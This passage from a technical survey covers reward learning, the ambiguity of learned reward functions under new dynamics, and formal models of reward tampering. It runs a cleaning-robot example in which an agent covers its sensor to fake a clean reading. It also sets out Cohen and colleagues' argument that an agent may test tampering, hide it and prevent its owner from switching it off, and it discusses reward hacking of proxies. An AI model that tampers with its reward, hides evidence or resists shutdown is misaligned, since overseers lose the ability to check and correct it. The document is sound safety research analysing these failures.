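Letting the reward depend only on the state and the action eliminates S'-redistribution, as Skalse and colleagues confirm, because x and y no longer have separate rewards that can be traded off against each other. But this restriction can make potential shaping, which was safe, unsafe.

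The formula for shaping contains Φ(s'), the potential of the next state, which a function of state and action generally can't use. But such a function can use its average under the training dynamics:

R'(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), with s' drawn from τ₁(s, a).

This is potential shaping followed by S'-redistribution, and in the training environment it is as harmless as either. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9, x has potential 0, y has potential 10, and the state where the agent chooses has potential 0. With equal chances of x and y, the action gets a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The agent loses 10 when it leaves y, and the discounted average of that loss is also 4.5, which cancels the bonus. When y becomes 90% likely, the average loss rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The bonus stays at 4.5 because it is a constant in the reward function, computed from the old probabilities, so the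 action looks 3.6 worse than it is.

This can happen even when transitions are deterministic. If an action always leads to the same next state, a reward function of state and action can include that state's potential in the reward for the action. If the dynamics change so that the action leads to a different state, the reward still includes the old state's potential.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the class of reward functions can remove some of their negative results. This helps only if the true reward belongs to the class and the learning algorithm never returns a reward function outside it.

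### How far apart compatible reward functions can be

The example with x and y concerned a single action. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version in Theorem 4.2, which covers any true reward function R₁ and any two transition functions τ₁ and τ₂. Whatever average reward we choose for each state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ, there is a reward function R₂ that has exactly those averages under τ₂ and differs from R₁ only by S'-redistribution under τ₁.

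The proof is short. If u and v are the new payments for x and y, the training data require

0.5u + 0.5v = 1,

and the wish for an average of −7 under the new dynamics requires

0.1u + 0.9v = −7.

These are two equations in two unknowns, and the solution is u = 11, v = −9. If the average is 100 instead of −7, the solution is u = −122.75, v = 124.75. Two different probability distributions always give independent equations, so a solution exists. If the dynamics change for every action in every state, the learned reward function could recommend anything.

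To compare whole reward functions, Skalse and Abate define a distance between them for a given τ and γ. They calculate it in three steps:

1. Replace each reward function by a standard representative. Among all the functions that differ from it only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, this is the shortest one, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared rewards.
2. Divide the representative by its length, so that scale no longer matters. (If the length is zero, leave it as it is.)
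3. Take half the ordinary straight-line distance between the two results.

In a simple example, an agent repeatedly chooses among the same three actions and always stays in the same state. Finding a reward function's representative then just means subtracting the average reward. Rewards of (2, 1, 0) become (1, 0, −1), and rewards of (2, 0, 1) become (1, −1, 0), both of which have length √2. After each is divided by its length, the straight-line distance between them is 1, and the distance between the reward functions is half that, 0.5. The distance between (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) is 1, and the distance between (2, 1, 0) and (25, 15, 5) is 0.

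A distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other. At distances in between, the best policies may or may not coincide. The reward functions above with distance 0.5 have the same best action but disagree about second place. Skalse and Abate also prove that the distance gives upper and lower bounds, up to constant factors, on the largest loss of true return an agent can suffer by moving to a policy that the wrong reward function prefers. The loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

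Their two main results on reward transfer apply to any data source that can't distinguish reward functions differing only by S'-redistribution under τ₁, including perfect demonstrators and both kinds of noisy demonstrator. Whenever τ₂ differs from τ₁, some two reward functions fit the same data but have different optimal policies under τ₂ (Theorem 52). Whatever the true reward function is, the set of functions that fit its data also has a diameter of 1 under τ₂ (Theorem 53). The set therefore contains pairs whose distance is arbitrarily close to the maximum, and either member of such a pair could be the true reward while the other is the learned one. The true reward can't be close to both members of such a pair, so at least one function that fits the data equally well is at a distance of about 0.5 or more from it. Knowing something about the true reward function in advance doesn't help on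 its own, because every such set has a diameter of 1.

The difference between τ₁ and τ₂ can be as small as a single action in a single state, so, surprisingly, a reward function learned in nearly the right environment may not be nearly right. Skalse and Abate explain this with a robot on a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. When the robot tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal chance, and it slips in the same way in the other three directions. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of the three rightward moves, −1 for each of the three leftward moves, and 0 for straight up or down. Another gives −1 for straight right, 2 for each rightward diagonal, 1 for straight left, −2 for each leftward diagonal, and 0 for straight up or down. On the slippery grid, both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go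 up or down. If the robot gets better wheels and stops slipping, only the straight moves happen, so it goes right under the first reward function and left under the second.

### What the worst case leaves open

In the grid example, the bad reward function has to reward the diagonals and penalize the straight line by amounts that exactly offset each other when the floor is slippery. The theorems prove that such functions exist among those that fit, but they don't establish how often a learning algorithm would choose one. Whether trained networks behave like this worst case is an empirical question.

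The smaller the change in dynamics, the more extreme the rewards must be to produce the same shift in average reward. If the probability of y rises from 50% to only 51%, rather than to 90%, the rewards that average 1 before and −7 after are 401 for x and −399 for y. An engineer who knows that no reward in this problem exceeds 10 in size can rule these out. With that limit, a small change in dynamics makes only a small difference to each step's average reward, in this case at most 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, although the effect on returns can still add up over many steps.

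Skalse and Abate sketch a less pessimistic analysis. If the true reward function is probably simple, and the algorithm prefers simple functions, then only ambiguity among simple functions matters. This preference would favour (1, 1) over (11, −9). *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) shows that, depending on the application, engineers can do better by choosing a reward function deliberately than by picking arbitrarily among the compatible ones. The better choice may even be a function that does not fit the data.

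Asking people to compare clips of behaviour can remove S'-redistribution, because their answers show how much they value each outcome, whereas demonstrations show only which gamble the demonstrator takes. In the idealised model of Skalse and colleagues, a person can compare a single transition with an empty clip, whose return is 0, and makes mistakes according to a Boltzmann formula. With β = 1, preferring the transition 73% of the time implies that its reward is 1. Asking about x and y separately therefore distinguishes (1, 1) from (11, −9). Complete data of this kind determine the reward of every possible transition. If people compare only whole trajectories from the start, potential shaping and the rewards on unreachable transitions remain undetermined.

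A reward function learned from such comparisons therefore keeps the right ranking of policies when a change in the dynamics only makes familiar transitions more or less likely, so it would still work for the robot on the grid. But the result depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes. A person who never errs reveals only which film is better, not by how much, and that may not be enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance.

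### The covered sensor

The cleaning robot's outcome reward and signal reward disagree only on steps that end with the cloth on the sensor, and the robot never takes such a step in training. It cannot cover a bare sensor. The training dynamics do allow it to wait in a dirty room with the cloth already in place, but it cannot reach that state.

Noisy demonstrations don't help with either. The demonstrator who presses the button on 1.4% of steps reveals only the penalty for pressing it. The theorems on noisy behaviour assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the demonstrator would do in states it never reaches. Such an observer could distinguish the two reward functions, because a demonstrator who wanted a clean room would mostly clean even with the cloth in place, while one who wanted a good reading would more often wait. An observer with only a record of behaviour never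 sees that choice. Comparing films of what the robot could do from its starting state doesn't help either, because none of them shows a covered sensor.

Nor does it help to make the reward function simpler. Suppose that, apart from the effort penalties, the reward depends on nothing but the state in which a step begins. S'-redistribution is then gone, and the whole reward function fits in four entries:

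| State | Outcome reward | Signal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Room clean, sensor bare | 1 | 1 |
| Room dirty, sensor bare | 0 | 0 |
| Room clean, sensor covered | 1 | 1 |
| Room dirty, sensor covered | 0 | 1 |

The training data determine the first two entries but not the last two. The entry in the bottom row is the λ of the mixtures between outcome and signal reward. If λ is 1, a robot with a working arm gets 8.95 by covering the sensor and then waiting, compared with 7 for always cleaning. Both totals are about 1 lower than before because the first step begins in a dirty room and gives no reward. If λ is 0, covering and waiting gets −0.05. Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible when training and use have very different reachable states, since the learned reward there depends mostly on which of the functions that fit the data the learning algorithm tends to select. A bias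 toward simple functions does not clearly favor either reward, because "the room is clean" and "the sensor reads clean" are about equally simple.

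## Mathematical results: when a learned reward carries over to new conditions

The worst-case theorems assume that all the data come from one environment and that the reward may be any function of the state, the action and the next state. Engineers can avoid these assumptions by restricting the reward function to a simpler form or by collecting demonstrations under several sets of dynamics. Under the right conditions, either step yields a reward function that works under untested dynamics.

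The guarantees extend to a tampering action only if, in some training environment, the measurement differed from the outcome and the feedback reflected the outcome rather than the measurement.

### Rewards that depend on the state alone

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks whose true reward depends only on the current state, such as reaching a place. They call a learned reward function "disentangled" if it has the same optimal policy as the true one under every dynamics in a given set. In their first theorem, they show that if all states of an environment are linked, any state-only reward that explains a noisy demonstrator's policy there equals the true reward plus a constant. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

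The proof starts from the fact that two such reward functions can differ only by potential shaping, averaged over the next states:

r'(s) − r(s) = γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. If one action leads from s to x and another leads from s to y, x and y must have the same potential. Chaining these equalities from state to state shows that Φ is the same everywhere, so it only adds a constant to the reward.

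This works if each action has a single result. If results are random, two actions can have the same average potential even though x and y have different potentials. For example, if every action leads to x or y with equal probability, the two states are linked, but no demonstration can reveal which is better because the agent's choices make no difference.

A stricter condition closes the gap. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) credits it to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). For each state, subtracting each other action's next-state probabilities from those of one chosen action gives a row of numbers per subtraction. An environment with |S| states needs |S| − 1 independent rows. The coin example fails this condition because every row is zero.

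Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that a reward function disentangled for all dynamics must depend on the state alone. The claim holds for rewards that depend only on state and action, but it fails if the reward may also depend on the next state, because potential shaping then leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics.

The AIRL algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the learner's, and trains the learner to make its steps harder to distinguish. The classifier scores a step from state s to state s' by g(s) + γh(s') − h(s). The h terms absorb the shaping, and g alone serves as the reward. In random environments with 16 states, this recovered the true reward. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped reward, and after the dynamics changed it did only slightly better than acting at random.

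The best-known test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs, then trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs, while a policy that another method copied from the demonstrations scored −58.8. The learned reward was good enough to produce a new gait, but training on the true reward gave a much higher score of 315.5.

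The restriction also lowered performance when conditions stayed the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version scored 1839.8, perhaps because the true reward there didn't depend on the state alone. The experiment with disabled legs took abilities away, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent gains access to something its training never included.

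The cleaning room has four states, two with a bare sensor and two with a covered one. While the button does nothing, no chain connects the two pairs, so the room supplies only two of the three independent rows required. Once the arm works, a bare sensor can stay bare or become covered, which completes the chain and supplies the third row. The state-only theorem then applies, but only to demonstrations made with a working arm.

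### Demonstrations under several dynamics

If the reward may depend on both state and action, one environment is never enough. Cao and colleagues prove that the complete policy of a noisy, maximum-entropy demonstrator leaves exactly one free number per state. For any choice of values v(s), the reward function

R(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

explains the observed policy π, where α measures how much the demonstrator values randomness. The policy alone can't distinguish a high reward now from a good position later.

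A second demonstrator with the same reward but different dynamics, or a different discount rate, gives a second formula for the same R. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for each state and action, with two unknown values per state. If the actions' effects vary enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of the equations' coefficients has rank 2|S| − 1, which a computer can check.

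In the cleaning room, determining the whole reward function requires a rank of 7. One demonstrator with a dead button and one with a working arm give a rank of only 5. Two demonstrators with working arms and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.5 are enough, because when the dynamics are equal and the discount rates differ, the condition reduces to the three independent rows. If both demonstrators have a dead button, no pair of discount rates is enough.

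Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can identify the reward if the state includes an "exogenous" variable, one that changes independently of the actions and the rest of the state, like the weather. Someone may love sunshine, but this never shows in their choices if they can't influence the weather.

The cloth is an exogenous variable until the robot gets its arm. Suppose the wind sometimes blows it over the sensor during training. A demonstrator who keeps cleaning at a penalty of 0.2 while the sensor is covered shows that λ, the reward for a dirty room with a "clean" reading, is at most 0.8. But the demonstrations don't determine k, a possible bonus for having the cloth on the sensor, whether the room is clean or dirty. Even with λ = 0, a learned reward with k above 0.085 makes it worthwhile for a robot with an arm to cover the sensor and then go on cleaning, which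 keeps the room clean but prevents the owner from checking it.

A capability gain can give the agent control over something it couldn't affect before, such as the weather. Preferences about the weather that were irrelevant to every earlier choice then start to matter.

### Finite data and environments outside the training set

The identifiability theorems assume that we know each demonstrator's policy exactly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) examines how many demonstrations are needed for an approximate answer, and in which environments to collect them. It builds on Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 result that demonstrations in one environment determine the reward only in certain directions, and that the reward transfers to a new environment if those directions overlap enough with the ones that matter there.

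In the active method, the learner first cycles through a list of environments. After that, it always requests a demonstration in the one expected to add the most information. For a new environment P, the loss of return from using the learned reward is at most of the order

d⋆ d_U / (nm) + g⊥(P) B²,

leaving out constants and logarithms in both terms. Here nm is the number of demonstrations, d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the listed environments determine, and d⋆ also takes account of noise. B is an upper limit on the size of the reward parameters. The factor g⊥(P) measures how strongly behaviour in P depends on directions that none of the listed environments determines. The bound assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that we know how noisy the demonstrator is.

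More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second. Villin and colleagues identify rewards in unreachable states as one source of undetermined directions. If a list has a hundred rooms with different shapes and brushes, but none where the sensor can be covered, then no number of cleaning demonstrations in those rooms will determine the reward for covering it. The active method can't fix this either, because it only chooses rooms from the list.

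The method works well on small simulated problems. In one test with ten quite different training environments and 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. It was 0.126 when the learner chose environments actively from the start, 0.196 when it took them in turn and 0.244 when it used only one. In a set of 100 mazes, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. The learner often picked mazes in which no goal was reachable. If a noisy demonstrator wanders evenly around such a maze, the learner can infer that none of the non-goal squares is attractive.

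*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* studies the problem from the teacher's side. Its main theorem is that some wrong reward function fits even unlimited feedback from an environment if the feature differences between the trajectories possible there don't span every direction that matters in other environments.

In the robot example, the two features are the discounted number of steps with a clean room and the discounted number of steps with a "clean" reading. Without the cloth, any two trajectories differ by the same amount in both features, so feedback can determine only the sum of the two weights. Covering and waiting matches plain waiting in the first feature but differs from it by 10 in the second, so comparing the two would separate the weights.

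The teaching algorithm picks environments that supply missing directions and then picks feedback within them. In a test with 50 grid layouts, the learned reward led to optimal behaviour in all ten that were held out. This is encouraging for a robot that moves to another building of the same kind. But the justification for testing on training layouts assumes that old and new environments come from the same distribution, and a new ability is likely to violate that assumption.

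Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, don't try to resolve the ambiguity. They pick one reward function by convention, for instance by setting the reward of "no treatment" to a fixed value in every state, and study how errors in estimating it affect behaviour in the new environment. With n₁ observed steps in the old environment and n₂ in the new one, their bound on the loss has the form

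C × √(a/√n₁ + b/√n₂),

up to logarithms. The constants a, b and C stay finite only if the data cover the situations that matter. In particular, the demonstrations must cover the states and actions that the best policy in the new environment visits. A sensor that was never covered in the old environment breaks this condition.

Hao and colleagues' method solves the equations for both environments together instead of learning the reward first and then using it. In a simulator of sepsis treatment with scarce demonstrations, this cut the error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss from the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The two environments differed in the probabilities of transitions but not in which transitions were possible, so the agent gained no new ability in this test.

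The convention can have no effect in one environment but determine the robot's behavior in another. Suppose the engineers learn a reward function of state and action from demonstrations with a dead button. The demonstrations fit equally well whether the engineers set the reward for waiting to 0 in every state or to 1 whenever the sensor is covered. After the robot gets its arm, it will keep cleaning under the first convention, even if the demonstrator cared only about the reading. Under the second, it will cover the sensor, even if the demonstrator cared only about the room.

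### What a demonstrator reveals by leaving the sensor alone

Now suppose an owner demonstrates in a room where she could cover the sensor, knows this, and still cleans at a penalty of c per step. Covering once and then waiting must then be worth no more to her than always cleaning:

10λ − 0.05 ≤ 10(1 − c), so λ ≤ 1 − c + 0.005.

With c = 0.2, the limit on λ is the familiar threshold of 0.805, which excludes pure signal reward but still allows a wide range of values. With c = 0.9, the limit falls to 0.105. An owner who cleans even when it is barely worth the effort therefore gives much stronger evidence that she places little value on a false reading.

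Changing the dynamics can have the same effect as raising the penalty. With a penalty of 0.2 and a worn brush that works only half the time, always cleaning is worth 3. An owner with a positive λ would have an extra reason to cover the sensor with the cloth, because it would hide her failed attempts while she kept cleaning. Covering once and then cleaning is worth 2.65 + 5.5λ, so if she leaves the sensor uncovered, her λ is at most about 0.064. If the brush doesn't work at all and she still leaves the sensor uncovered in a dirty room, λ can be at most 0.005. The room where cleaning is impossible is the most informative, as were the mazes with no reachable goal.

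The bound guarantees good behaviour only in conditions at least as favourable to cleaning as those in the demonstration. After a demonstration at c = 0.2, a learner might learn λ = 0.7. The robot will clean as long as the penalty stays at 0.2, but it will cover the sensor if the penalty rises to 0.5, because the threshold there is only 0.505. Engineers relying on such demonstrations should therefore collect them in conditions where tampering is more tempting than it will be in use.

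A noisy demonstrator can reveal the value of λ, not only a limit on it. While the sensor is bare, the Boltzmann-rational owner with β = 5 and a working arm covers it on 1.4% of steps if λ = 0 and on 14.6% if λ = 0.5. With a dead button, both figures would be 1.4%.

These results depend on what the feedback tracks. A judge who compares recordings of the sensor readings and never sees the room can't tell a dirty room with a covered sensor from a clean one, so a learner that trusts the judge's verdicts will conclude that λ = 1. A demonstrator whose pay depends on the reading would cover the sensor, which rules out every λ below 0.805. The theorems on several environments still hold in these cases, but the learner recovers signal reward.

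### Assuming a choice that nobody had

The learner must also know which options the demonstrator was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the learner gets these options wrong. In the paper's example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy package because she hasn't noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she prefers flashy packaging and higher prices.

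Suppose the owner demonstrates cleaning before anyone has thought of the cloth, but the learner assumes that she could have used it. It starts with equal belief in outcome reward and signal reward. It also assumes that she chose among cleaning, waiting, and covering then waiting, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each return. Under outcome reward, she would almost certainly clean. Under signal reward, the probability of cleaning is

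e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁰ + e⁹·⁹⁵) ≈ 0.125.

The probability the learner assigns to the signal reward drops from 50% to 11% after one demonstration and to 1.5% after a second. If the learner had used the correct set of options, the probability would have stayed at 50%, because cleaning was the best available choice under both rewards. An owner who cared only about the reading would have given the same demonstrations, and the learner would have ended up with the same misplaced confidence.

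If the owner does want a clean room, the mistake leads to the right answer by chance. Freedman and colleagues found something similar in simulated grid worlds. When the learner wrongly assumed the person had extra options, its policy lost an average of 0.04 less than with the correct set if the best option was one the person really had, and 0.228 more if it wasn't. Which case applies to the cleaning robot depends on whether λ is above 0.805, which is what the learner is trying to find out.

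These averages come from 24 randomly generated cases per type of mistake and vary widely. In most cases the mistake didn't change the robot's policy enough to matter. The imagined options made the learner less confident on average in these experiments but make it more confident in the cleaning example, so the direction of the error depends on the case.

The results were by far the worst when the learner's list of options included some the person lacked, among them the best option, and omitted some she had. In these cases, the average loss was 2.059 and the largest was 24.7. The person's best available choice could be the worst option on the learner's list, so the learner would infer the opposite of what she wanted.

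Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a large assumed set of options, since this makes the worst type of mistake less likely. In the tampering example, a learner that follows this advice by treating every new option as one the owner has already declined will tend to avoid covering the sensor, but it will also tend to avoid a better mop. Freedman and colleagues also propose that the robot ask the person which options she had. The cleaning robot would ask its owner whether she knew that she could cover the sensor.

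## Formal models of agents that can interfere with their own reward

The theorems on reward learning show which reward functions are consistent with the data. In formal models of agents, the reward is given, and the question is whether the agent would use a new way of changing its own measurements.

### Feedback that the agent can change

Most reinforcement learning simulators deliver the reward through a channel that no action can affect. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the "secure feedback assumption" in *REALab* and expect it to fail in many important applications, particularly those where people provide the feedback. For example, a personal assistant program could make its user dependent on addictive games. The user's preferences would then be easier to predict and satisfy, and the program's ratings would go up.

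If a model assumes that feedback is secure, a capability gain looks harmless because of that assumption. In a model of the cleaning room that assumes secure feedback, the robot's reward always equals the outcome reward, so even a robot with an arm gains nothing by hanging a cloth over the sensor.

Kumar and colleagues replace the assumption with a "corrupt feedback MDP". At each step, the agent takes an action and can send a query K to the person or program that provides the feedback. The provider gives a true answer D, but the agent receives c(S', K, D), where S' is the new state of the world and c is a corruption function. In the cleaning room, c changes nothing while the sensor is bare, and turns "dirty" into "clean" when the cloth is on it. During training, the robot only visits states where c changes nothing, but the arm lets it reach states where c can change the answer.

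Their simulator has no separate reward channel. It can store the reward as the distance between a "base block" and an "offset block", which the agent can push like any other object. To record a new reward, the simulator places the offset block relative to the base block's *original* position. If the agent pushes the offset block, the next update repairs the error, but if it pushes the base block 3 units away, every later reading is 3 too high. The cloth works like a displaced base block, because a single action corrupts all later feedback.

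The queries are relevant to reward ambiguity because Kumar and colleagues allow questions about actions that the agent has not taken. Before covering the sensor, a robot could ask whether it should, while the answer can still reach it intact. The answer would supply information that no training run contains, but only if someone has thought of the action.

### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

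Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out which agents have a reason to tamper with their reward. The diagrams show the agent's decisions as squares, its objective as diamonds and everything else as circles. A solid arrow from X to Y means X may affect Y. Dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it makes a decision.

An instrumental goal, in their definition, is an event that the agent can cause and that increases its observed reward. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to its reward. Leaving out the effort penalties, the cleaning room under signal reward has these arrows before the robot gets its arm:

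action → room → reading → reward

cloth → reading

Without the arm, no arrow leads from the action to the cloth, so covering the sensor can't be an instrumental goal. The arm adds this arrow and completes the path action → cloth → reading → reward. Under outcome reward, the arrow into the reward starts at the room instead of the reading, so the cloth has no path to the reward, with or without the arm.

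The diagrams can rule out an incentive to tamper, but they can't prove there is one, because a path shows only that an incentive is possible. If hanging the cloth carried a penalty above 2, the arrows would be the same, but covering the sensor would not increase the agent's total reward.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two problems, which need different remedies. In *reward function tampering*, the agent alters the program that computes its reward, or the feedback that trains this program. In *RF-input tampering* (RF stands for "reward function"), the agent gives the program misleading input, as the cleaning robot does with its cloth.

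Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward function tampering with a version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid. The user wants diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks. The user corrects the program if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and 1. A standard agent, which maximises whatever reward it will observe, sets both rewards to 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

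Another design, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, has the agent judge predicted futures by its present reward function. The agent then has no reason to install a program that gives more reward, because the extra reward doesn't count under its present function. But if it predicts that a corrected program would make it collect diamonds later, which its present function doesn't reward, its best plan is to avoid the user and gather rocks. To remove this incentive, Everitt and colleagues have the agent plan as if its present reward function would guide all its later actions. The agent then doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects the program and the agent gathers diamonds.

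Alternatively, the agent can treat the intended reward function as an unknown quantity and the user's corrections as evidence about it.

| How the agent values its plans | Possible incentive |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will observe | To tamper with the reward function or its inputs |
| By its present reward function, allowing for later changes | To keep its reward function from changing |
| By its present reward function, ignoring later changes | None to influence the reward function |
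| By the intended reward function, which it learns from user data | To make the data more informative |

These results hold however capable the agent is, but they depend on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption would fail if, for example, other people could inspect the program and cooperated only with agents whose reward function they liked.

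If the robot has learned signal reward, judging plans by its present reward function won't stop it from covering the sensor. That function rewards a reading of "clean", and covering the sensor produces that reading without changing the function. Everitt and colleagues propose computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of directly from its observations. A robot that has hung a cloth over the sensor knows that the reading doesn't show whether the room is clean, so a reward based on its belief about the room wouldn't go up.

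But the reward ambiguity reappears in the robot's beliefs. As long as the sensor was right, the robot believed "the room is clean" on exactly the steps when it believed "the reading is clean". Training data from that period don't determine which of these beliefs should earn reward. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly, and that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function.

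### An agent that tests what its reward depends on

In these models, the designer faces the ambiguity. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that faces it too, because the agent has to work out what its rewards depend on. If large rewards have always followed a satisfactory state of the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied people, and "no observation can refute that".

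The agent doesn't have to believe this from the start. It only has to find the idea likely enough to be worth testing. Suppose the cleaning robot has its arm and believes with probability p that it gets signal reward, and otherwise outcome reward. It can cover the sensor once and look at the reward for that step. If the reward is 0.95, it never cleans again, for a total of 9.95. If the reward is −0.05, it goes back to cleaning, for a total of 7.15. Always cleaning is worth 8 under both hypotheses, so the test pays if

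9.95p + 7.15(1 − p) > 8,

which means p above about 0.30. A robot that had to commit to covering and waiting without seeing the result would need p above 0.805.

Being able to learn from the result therefore makes tampering worthwhile at a much lower level of confidence, and a more patient robot needs even less. A failed test sets the robot back by 0.85 whatever the discount factor γ, but a successful test brings a gain on every later step. With γ = 0.99, the robot should run the test if p is above 0.04.

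This strengthens the last step of the argument about capability gains. An agent with a fixed reward function goes wrong only if it has learned an unintended one, whereas Cohen and colleagues' agent only has to consider the unintended one possible. If a computer sends the reward based on the reading, the test will confirm the signal reward hypothesis. An owner who checks the room and withholds the reward can refute that hypothesis, but not the more basic one that the reward is whatever number arrives in the robot's memory, which a more capable robot could test next.

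Cohen and colleagues state their assumptions explicitly. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and plans accordingly.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal.
4. Testing this hypothesis costs little, whichever hypothesis is true.
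5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1, 2 and 6 are about capability. Assumption 5 is partly about capability, because it concerns what an agent can achieve when it has many actions to choose from. Assumptions 5 and 6 also support a much stronger conclusion than that the agent will tamper. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports that Cohen and colleagues conclude such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy.

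Assumption 3 introduces the reward ambiguity, and it is open to dispute. The patient robot in the example runs the test unless it considers outcome reward at least 23 times as likely as signal reward. A designer who hopes the agent will find "clean rooms" a more natural goal than "clean readings" would therefore need that bias to be strong.

Assumption 4 fails if the test is dangerous for the agent. Suppose the owner might notice the cloth after the first step and switch the robot off for good. With γ = 0.9, a 22% chance of this is enough to deter even a robot that is certain it gets signal reward. But a more capable robot may be better at hiding the cloth or preventing the owner from switching it off, so this protection may weaken as capability grows.

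Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies and have concerns about all of them. One is myopia, making the agent care only about the near future. A completely myopic robot, with γ = 0, covers the sensor only if p is above 0.85. This helps, but it doesn't rule out tampering that yields reward immediately. Another is risk aversion. A robot that judges each plan by its worst case will keep cleaning, because cleaning is worth 8 under either hypothesis and the test may yield only 7.15. The same caution would make it reject a better mop that might not work.

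The argument also assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. Hear This Idea's interview about the paper, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, discusses this assumption.

Cohen and colleagues' result is compatible with the last row of the table, where an agent that learns the intended reward function has no incentive except to gather better evidence. The two agents consider different hypotheses. Everitt and colleagues point out that their agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from data how the evidence relates to that reward, and the designer has to specify this. If the specification excludes the possibility that a "clean" reading is the goal, no test will lead the agent to that conclusion, but if the possibility is included, the agent may gather better evidence by covering the sensor to see what happens.

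### Proxies that are safe only for a limited agent

In their paper on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the true one. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank any two of the agent's available policies in opposite ways. Giving the agent more policies can therefore make a safe proxy hackable.

One of their examples is a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward gives 1 for each clean room, but the proxy gives 1 only for a clean attic. If the robot's battery lasts for only one room, cleaning the attic scores higher than any other option under the proxy, and no option scores higher than it under the true reward, so the two are unhackable. If the battery lasts for two rooms, the robot can clean the bedroom and the kitchen. This scores 2 under the true reward and 0 under the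 proxy, while cleaning only the attic scores 1 under both. The proxy is now hackable, although neither reward function has changed.

The best policies under the proxy all include cleaning the attic, so a robot that maximises the proxy does at least as well with the new battery as with the old one. Skalse and colleagues still use the stricter definition because they don't assume that training reaches the best policy. Training might move a robot from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, which would increase the proxy but lower the true reward.

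Their two main theorems show how much the set of policies matters. On any finite set, apart from degenerate cases such as a set of only two policies, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that neither ranks all policies the same way as the reward function nor treats them all as equal. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the theorem for some degenerate cases that Skalse and colleagues overlooked.) But if the agent can continuously vary the probability of each action, no such proxy exists. Even with the small battery, a robot that cleans the attic on half of all days earns 0.5 under both reward functions, while one that always cleans the bedroom earns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

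Once the cleaning robot's arm makes outcome reward and signal reward disagree, the theorem implies, without any calculation of returns, that the pair is hackable. Outcome reward and the half-and-half mixture of the two rewards are also a hackable pair, even though cleaning is still the best policy under the mixture. The mixture ranks covering and then waiting, worth 4.95, above cleaning every other step, worth about 4.2, while outcome reward ranks them the other way round. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

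*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a more lenient definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the proxy's best policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. For example, a reference policy that cleans on a random half of all steps has a true return of 4. The mixture is not hackable relative to this policy, because its best policy has a true return of 8, but signal reward is hackable, because its best policy has a true return of −0.05. Both proxies match the true reward on every step the reference policy takes, so even a perfect correlation in the training data gives no protection against a new action.

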